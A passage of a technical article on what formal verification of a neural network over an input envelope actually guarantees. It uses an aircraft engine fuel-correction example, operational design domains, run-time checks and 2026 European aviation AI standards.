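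A verifier based on mixed-integer programming could search all the hulls at once with the same constraints. Separate runs are usually more convenient, because they show which clusters fail and each run needs only the weights of one cluster. Neither approach covers more than the hull of all the data, since every cluster hull lies inside it. For the six points, the three hulls are line segments, which would contain almost no new points.

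Low coverage matters less in optimisation than in verification. An optimiser chooses its own inputs, so a trust region that is too small only makes it miss some good solutions. A deployed classifier must classify every input it receives, including those between the verified regions, where it has no guarantee.

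## Stating what the guarantee claims

A proof over an envelope can support several claims, which rest on different assumptions. Suppose a network reads five measurements from an aircraft engine (inlet temperature, inlet pressure, two shaft speeds and the throttle position) and outputs a correction to the fuel flow. The engineers want the correction never to exceed 10%. They fit a min-max box to 600 recordings, and a verifier proves that the limit holds everywhere in the box. They then draw 1,000 new recordings, and 985 of them fall inside the box.

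### Three claims from one proof

The engineers could write any of these statements:

1. Envelope claim: "For every combination of the five readings within the listed ranges, the network's correction is at most 10%."
2. Coverage claim: "With 95% confidence, the correction is at most 10% for at least 97.7% of new readings from the source we sampled."
3. Run-time claim: "The system uses the network only when all five readings are within the listed ranges, and the correction is then at most 10%."

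The envelope claim is a theorem about the network. It requires a sound verifier and a deployed network that computes the function the verifier analysed, including rounding. It requires no assumption about the data, so a guessed box would support an equally valid claim. For the same reason, it does not show how often real readings fall inside the box.

The coverage claim adds the binomial bound on held-out points, which is 97.7% for 985 out of 1,000. It assumes that the 1,000 recordings are independent draws from the operating distribution, that they had no influence on the box, and that the distribution stays the same. The 95% confidence level means that if many teams each drew a fresh sample and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. The 97.7% is an average over all operation, so if cold starts made up 1% of readings, the box could miss every one and the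 coverage claim could still be true.

The run-time claim replaces the statistics with a check on each input. The check has to use the same numbers that the network receives, and the system needs an acceptable fallback when a reading fails the check. This claim is the most useful to an operator because it applies to the current reading and not just to an average.

### Testing without a proof

The engineers could also run the network on all 1,000 new recordings. If no correction exceeds 10%, the same binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of new readings satisfy the limit. This bound is higher than the 97.7% from the coverage claim, and it requires neither a box nor a verifier.

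Testing the network directly on the same held-out recordings gives a bound at least as high as the one obtained from the box. The proof ensures that every held-out reading inside the box satisfies the limit, so at least as many readings satisfy the limit as fall inside the box, and a higher count gives a higher bound. The coverage claim alone is therefore a poor reason to verify an envelope.

The proof adds protection against worst cases. Suppose the network exceeds the limit in a small region of readings that comes up once in a million draws. A test on 1,000 recordings would miss that region 99.9% of the time, but the proof would fail if the region were inside the box. Such rare failures matter because inputs are not always random draws. An attacker can search for the region, and in a control loop the network's output influences the next reading, which could keep the engine there.

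Testing also can't practically establish very small probabilities. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that violations occur in at most one reading in a billion would take about three billion test readings without a failure. Measuring coverage that precisely would take just as many, so the coverage claim has the same problem. The run-time claim avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a probability, but the whole system is then only as safe as its fallback.

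### When the inputs shift

Let S be an envelope on which a verifier has proved the property. For any input distribution Q,

probability of a violation under Q ≤ 1 − Q(S),

where Q(S) is the coverage under Q. If the distribution changes, the coverage changes with it, but the proof over S remains valid.

Suppose the engine's box allows inlet temperatures from −12 °C to 36 °C, and the original temperatures followed a normal distribution with a mean of 12 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. The airline then moves the engines to colder routes, which lowers the mean but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. For simplicity, assume the other four readings always stay within their ranges.

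The earlier tests also provide some information about the new routes. They are compatible with failures on up to 0.3% of the original readings. If the new routes have colder air, the worst case is that the failures are on the coldest 0.3%, which are all the readings below −10 °C.

| Mean temperature | Readings that the proof covers | Worst case that the old tests allow |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (original) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
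| 0 °C | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| −12 °C | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| −24 °C | 6.7% | 4.0% |

The envelope claim is true in every row, but the coverage claim applies only to the original source. Repeating its 97.7% for the colder routes would be wrong, since the proof supports at most 93.3% there. The network may still behave well at temperatures below −12 °C, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The proof has only a small advantage in this table, but a much larger one when the new inputs are concentrated in a small part of the box. Suppose one aircraft spends a month at a base where the inlet temperature stays between −12 °C and −10 °C. Only about one in 600 of the original readings was in that range, so a network that failed on every reading in that range would still have had a one-in-five chance of passing the 1,000 tests. The proof therefore covers the whole month even though the tests guarantee nothing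 about it.

A shift can also produce new combinations of values seen in the training data. For example, a worn engine might need more throttle to reach the same shaft speed. If each reading stays within its training range, the box still contains the combination. The box's empty corners make a proof harder to obtain, but they also extend the guarantee to combinations that the data never included.

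Once recordings from the new routes exist, running the network on them gives at least as strong a probability bound as counting how many fall in the box. The proof is most helpful before then. Engineers can already use weather records to predict how often the temperature will fall below −12 °C, though they would need a separate reason to expect the other four readings to stay in range.

### Verifiers that assume a distribution

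Some verifiers calculate the probability of a violation instead of trying to rule violations out. The user supplies the input distribution as a formula. The verifier splits the input region into boxes, finds some where the property always holds and others where it always fails, and adds up the probability of each group. The total probability of the undecided boxes is the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and further splitting narrows that gap.

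The network from the first section that computes the absolute value of x is a simple example. Suppose x is uniformly distributed from −2 to 2 and the property is that the output is at most 1.5. Splitting the region into four intervals of length 1 shows that the property holds between −1 and 1, so the probability of a violation is between 0% and 50%. Halving the two outer intervals shows that the property holds from −1.5 to 1.5 and fails everywhere else, so the probability is exactly 25%.

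An ordinary verifier would report a counterexample such as 1.8 and stop. A probabilistic verifier can still give a useful result when violations are rare, including when the only counterexamples are implausible inputs. But the result depends on the assumed distribution. If x instead has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the same intervals give a violation probability of about 0.26%.

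David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter published a verifier of this type in 2024 that uses the bound propagation and splitting techniques of ordinary verifiers. It reduced solving times on several earlier benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Luca Marzari and colleagues' ε-ProVe (2024) replaces part of the proof with sampling. It draws random points from a region and uses their extreme outputs as statistical limits, much as Wilks used the extreme values of a sample. The regions it returns satisfy the property on at least a chosen share of their volume, with a stated confidence. As with boxes and hulls, this share may differ greatly from the share of real inputs that satisfy the property.

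The coverage claim needs only a sample from the operating distribution, whereas these exact calculations need a formula for it. If the formula understates the probability of some events by up to one percentage point, the true violation probability can be up to one percentage point higher than calculated, so a result of one in a million could really be about 1%. Probabilistic verification therefore seems best suited to inputs whose distribution somebody has set or measured carefully, such as simulator settings or the noise of a calibrated sensor, rather than the photographs a car's camera will take, for which nobody has such a formula.

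### Checking each input at run time

Checking whether a reading is in the engine's box takes ten comparisons. Checking a hull requires solving a linear program for each input, which may be too slow for a control loop or take an unpredictable amount of time. To check an envelope around hidden-layer values, as in the Audi proof, the system must first run the early layers, which it does anyway.

A reading outside the box triggers the fallback even if the network would have handled it correctly. With 1.5% of readings outside the box and one reading per second, the fallback triggers about 54 times an hour. These triggers would probably cluster, for instance during a cold start. Widening the box would make them less frequent but the proof harder.

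A simpler safeguard is to check the output and switch to the fallback whenever the correction exceeds 10%. This enforces the limit for every input and requires no proof. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of output monitoring among the protections for a network in an aircraft. Such monitoring works for any property of the form "if the input is in X, the output is in Y", because the system has access to both the input and the output.

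With a proof as well as an output check, the engineers know before the flight that the network will not break the limit inside the box, so the check will never take the network out of use there at a bad moment. A proof can also establish properties that compare many inputs, such as robustness to small changes, which a system that processes one input at a time can't check from its output.

A reading can pass the membership check without being on-distribution, meaning typical of the data. For example, full throttle with both shaft speeds near idle could pass, because each value is within its own range. The correction would still be at most 10%, but the network's accuracy on ordinary test data would not be evidence that the correction is good.

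Statistical performance guarantees need a separate check that inputs in operation match the training distribution. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that performance on unseen data requires inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list monitoring the environmental conditions in operation and checking that they match the training distribution as separate items. A box can be a rough first filter for unfamiliar inputs, but it should not be the only one.

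### What a valid guarantee can miss

None of the three claims covers what the network does outside the box. Inside it, the proof shows only that the network satisfies the stated property, which may not be the right requirement. If a cold engine can tolerate a correction of only 8%, a proof of the 10% limit is still correct, but the engine may be damaged. Likewise, a proof that the network gives every sentence in a region the same label guarantees the wrong label for any sentence there that belongs to another class.

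The data may also have missed a condition. If nobody recorded the engine in an Arctic winter, the temperature there would fall outside the box and the run-time check would reject the reading. But ice on the pressure probe could distort the measured pressure while leaving it within its usual range. The check would then accept the reading, and the limit would hold for the measured values even though they no longer describe the engine.

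Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar case. Their network handles takeoffs, and its domain specifies only altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The aircraft then operates in warmer air than the training data covered. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, the network gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. The input is within the limits for altitude and Mach number, but the domain should also have included air temperature.

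They call such inputs "Novelty" data and warn that a monitor may not detect them. They argue that if it could, the relevant feature would already be one of the parameters. A monitor can still catch some of these errors when the output leaves its permitted range, but the main remedy is to identify the right parameters during development. A larger training set or a tighter envelope would not help if nobody recorded the missing variable.

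### Domains that engineers prescribe

An operational design domain is a set of conditions that engineers specify for a system. Kaakai and colleagues start with all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole product should work, then assign each part of the system the subset in which it must function. The description can include weather, altitude, sensor failures and, where relevant, how often each condition occurs. A probabilistic verifier could use these frequencies to define its input distribution.

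An envelope fitted to the training data can differ from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system has to work in. In the takeoff example, the engineers allow Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. They find too little data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the network to altitudes of at least 0 feet and leave the rest of the domain to other parts of the system. A box fitted to the data would have left out the altitudes below sea level without anyone deciding what should happen there.

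Prescribed domains can also be wrong. A domain that stops at Mach 0.4 may be too small for heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed that speed during takeoff and might reach Mach 0.5. A box fitted to recorded flights would have included the higher speeds if the recordings came from cargo aircraft, but might have missed them if they came from passenger aircraft. Comparing the prescribed domain with the range of the data is an easy way to find such errors before the system is put into operation.

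A prescribed domain can also include inputs that cannot occur. Kaakai and colleagues point out that no runway exists at 15,000 feet, so the corner with Mach 0 at that altitude cannot occur during takeoff. But engineers can't dismiss a counterexample in a prescribed domain merely because it is far from the training data, as they might with one in a fitted box. They have said that the system must work throughout that domain, so they should fix the network or formally change the domain.

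For a network that takes altitude and speed as inputs, the prescribed domain can serve as the verification domain without fitting an envelope. This isn't possible for a camera network, because its inputs are pixels rather than domain parameters such as lighting, rain, fog and permitted hours of operation, which Torens and Gupta give as examples. A proof over a box of pixels or activations therefore doesn't establish that the proven property holds in "daylight without fog".

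The engineers could connect the two by photographing each prescribed combination of light and weather and counting how many images fall inside the fitted envelope. With the 59 points per test calculated earlier for 95% coverage, twenty combinations would take 1,180 photographs. Testing each combination separately would reveal a condition that the envelope misses, even one too rare to affect average coverage.

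### Filling a prescribed domain with tests

According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance calls for test data to cover the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness, but does not settle how to demonstrate this. They propose dividing the domain into cells and requiring at least one test in every relevant cell. They use "coverage" to mean the share of cells with a test, not the probability that a new input falls inside a region.

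The study's example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its state has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. The study keeps the intruder in level flight and ignores the previous advisory, which leaves 192,000 cells.

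The study also removes cells from the tests when physical limits rule out a near collision, which it defines as an altitude difference below 100 feet. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 533 feet in ten seconds, so aircraft more than 633 feet apart in altitude with ten seconds left cannot get that close. The study also removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 cells.

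The team's 1.97 million recorded states came from earlier simulations run for other purposes, and they reached only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Even a large dataset can therefore leave most of a domain empty. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination seems too strong. The reduction ignores the previous advisory, so one test counts for all nine of its values, but the system uses that variable to keep its advice consistent. The reduction also excludes aircraft that are moving apart, which assumes that the system will not bring them back together. It could create a collision risk by wrongly telling a pilot who is descending away from an intruder to climb.

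The paper acknowledges that a test in a cell does not show that the network behaves correctly throughout it. A verifier could treat each cell as a small box, 30 feet by 200 feet per minute by one second, and check a property at every point in it. The study didn't try this, but the approach is promising for a network with so few inputs. The proved cells would form the part of the prescribed domain covered by a guarantee, and the system would need another safeguard in the unproved cells.

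The convex hull of the test data is a weaker measure of completeness. Stefani and colleagues cite Hirschle and others, who found that a hull has a clear boundary but does not reflect how densely the data fill it. If the tests were all at the corners of a domain, their hull could contain the entire domain while every cell in the middle was empty.

### European rules and standards in 2026

EASA's requirements are still developing. EASA (2026) lists three recent documents: the second issue of its concept paper on AI (March 2024), a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (10 November 2025), and a proposed third issue of the concept paper (3 June 2026). The third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August.

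Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Stefani and colleagues call complete domain coverage a mandate, but the text they quote comes from guidance that anticipates future rules.

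The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Kaakai and colleagues developed their description of domains as one of the standard's foundations. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE's September presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working-group page gave 31 December 2026.

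EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. An envelope claim could be part of that evidence, but an applicant would also have to show how much of the declared domain the envelope contains and how the system behaves in the rest of that domain.
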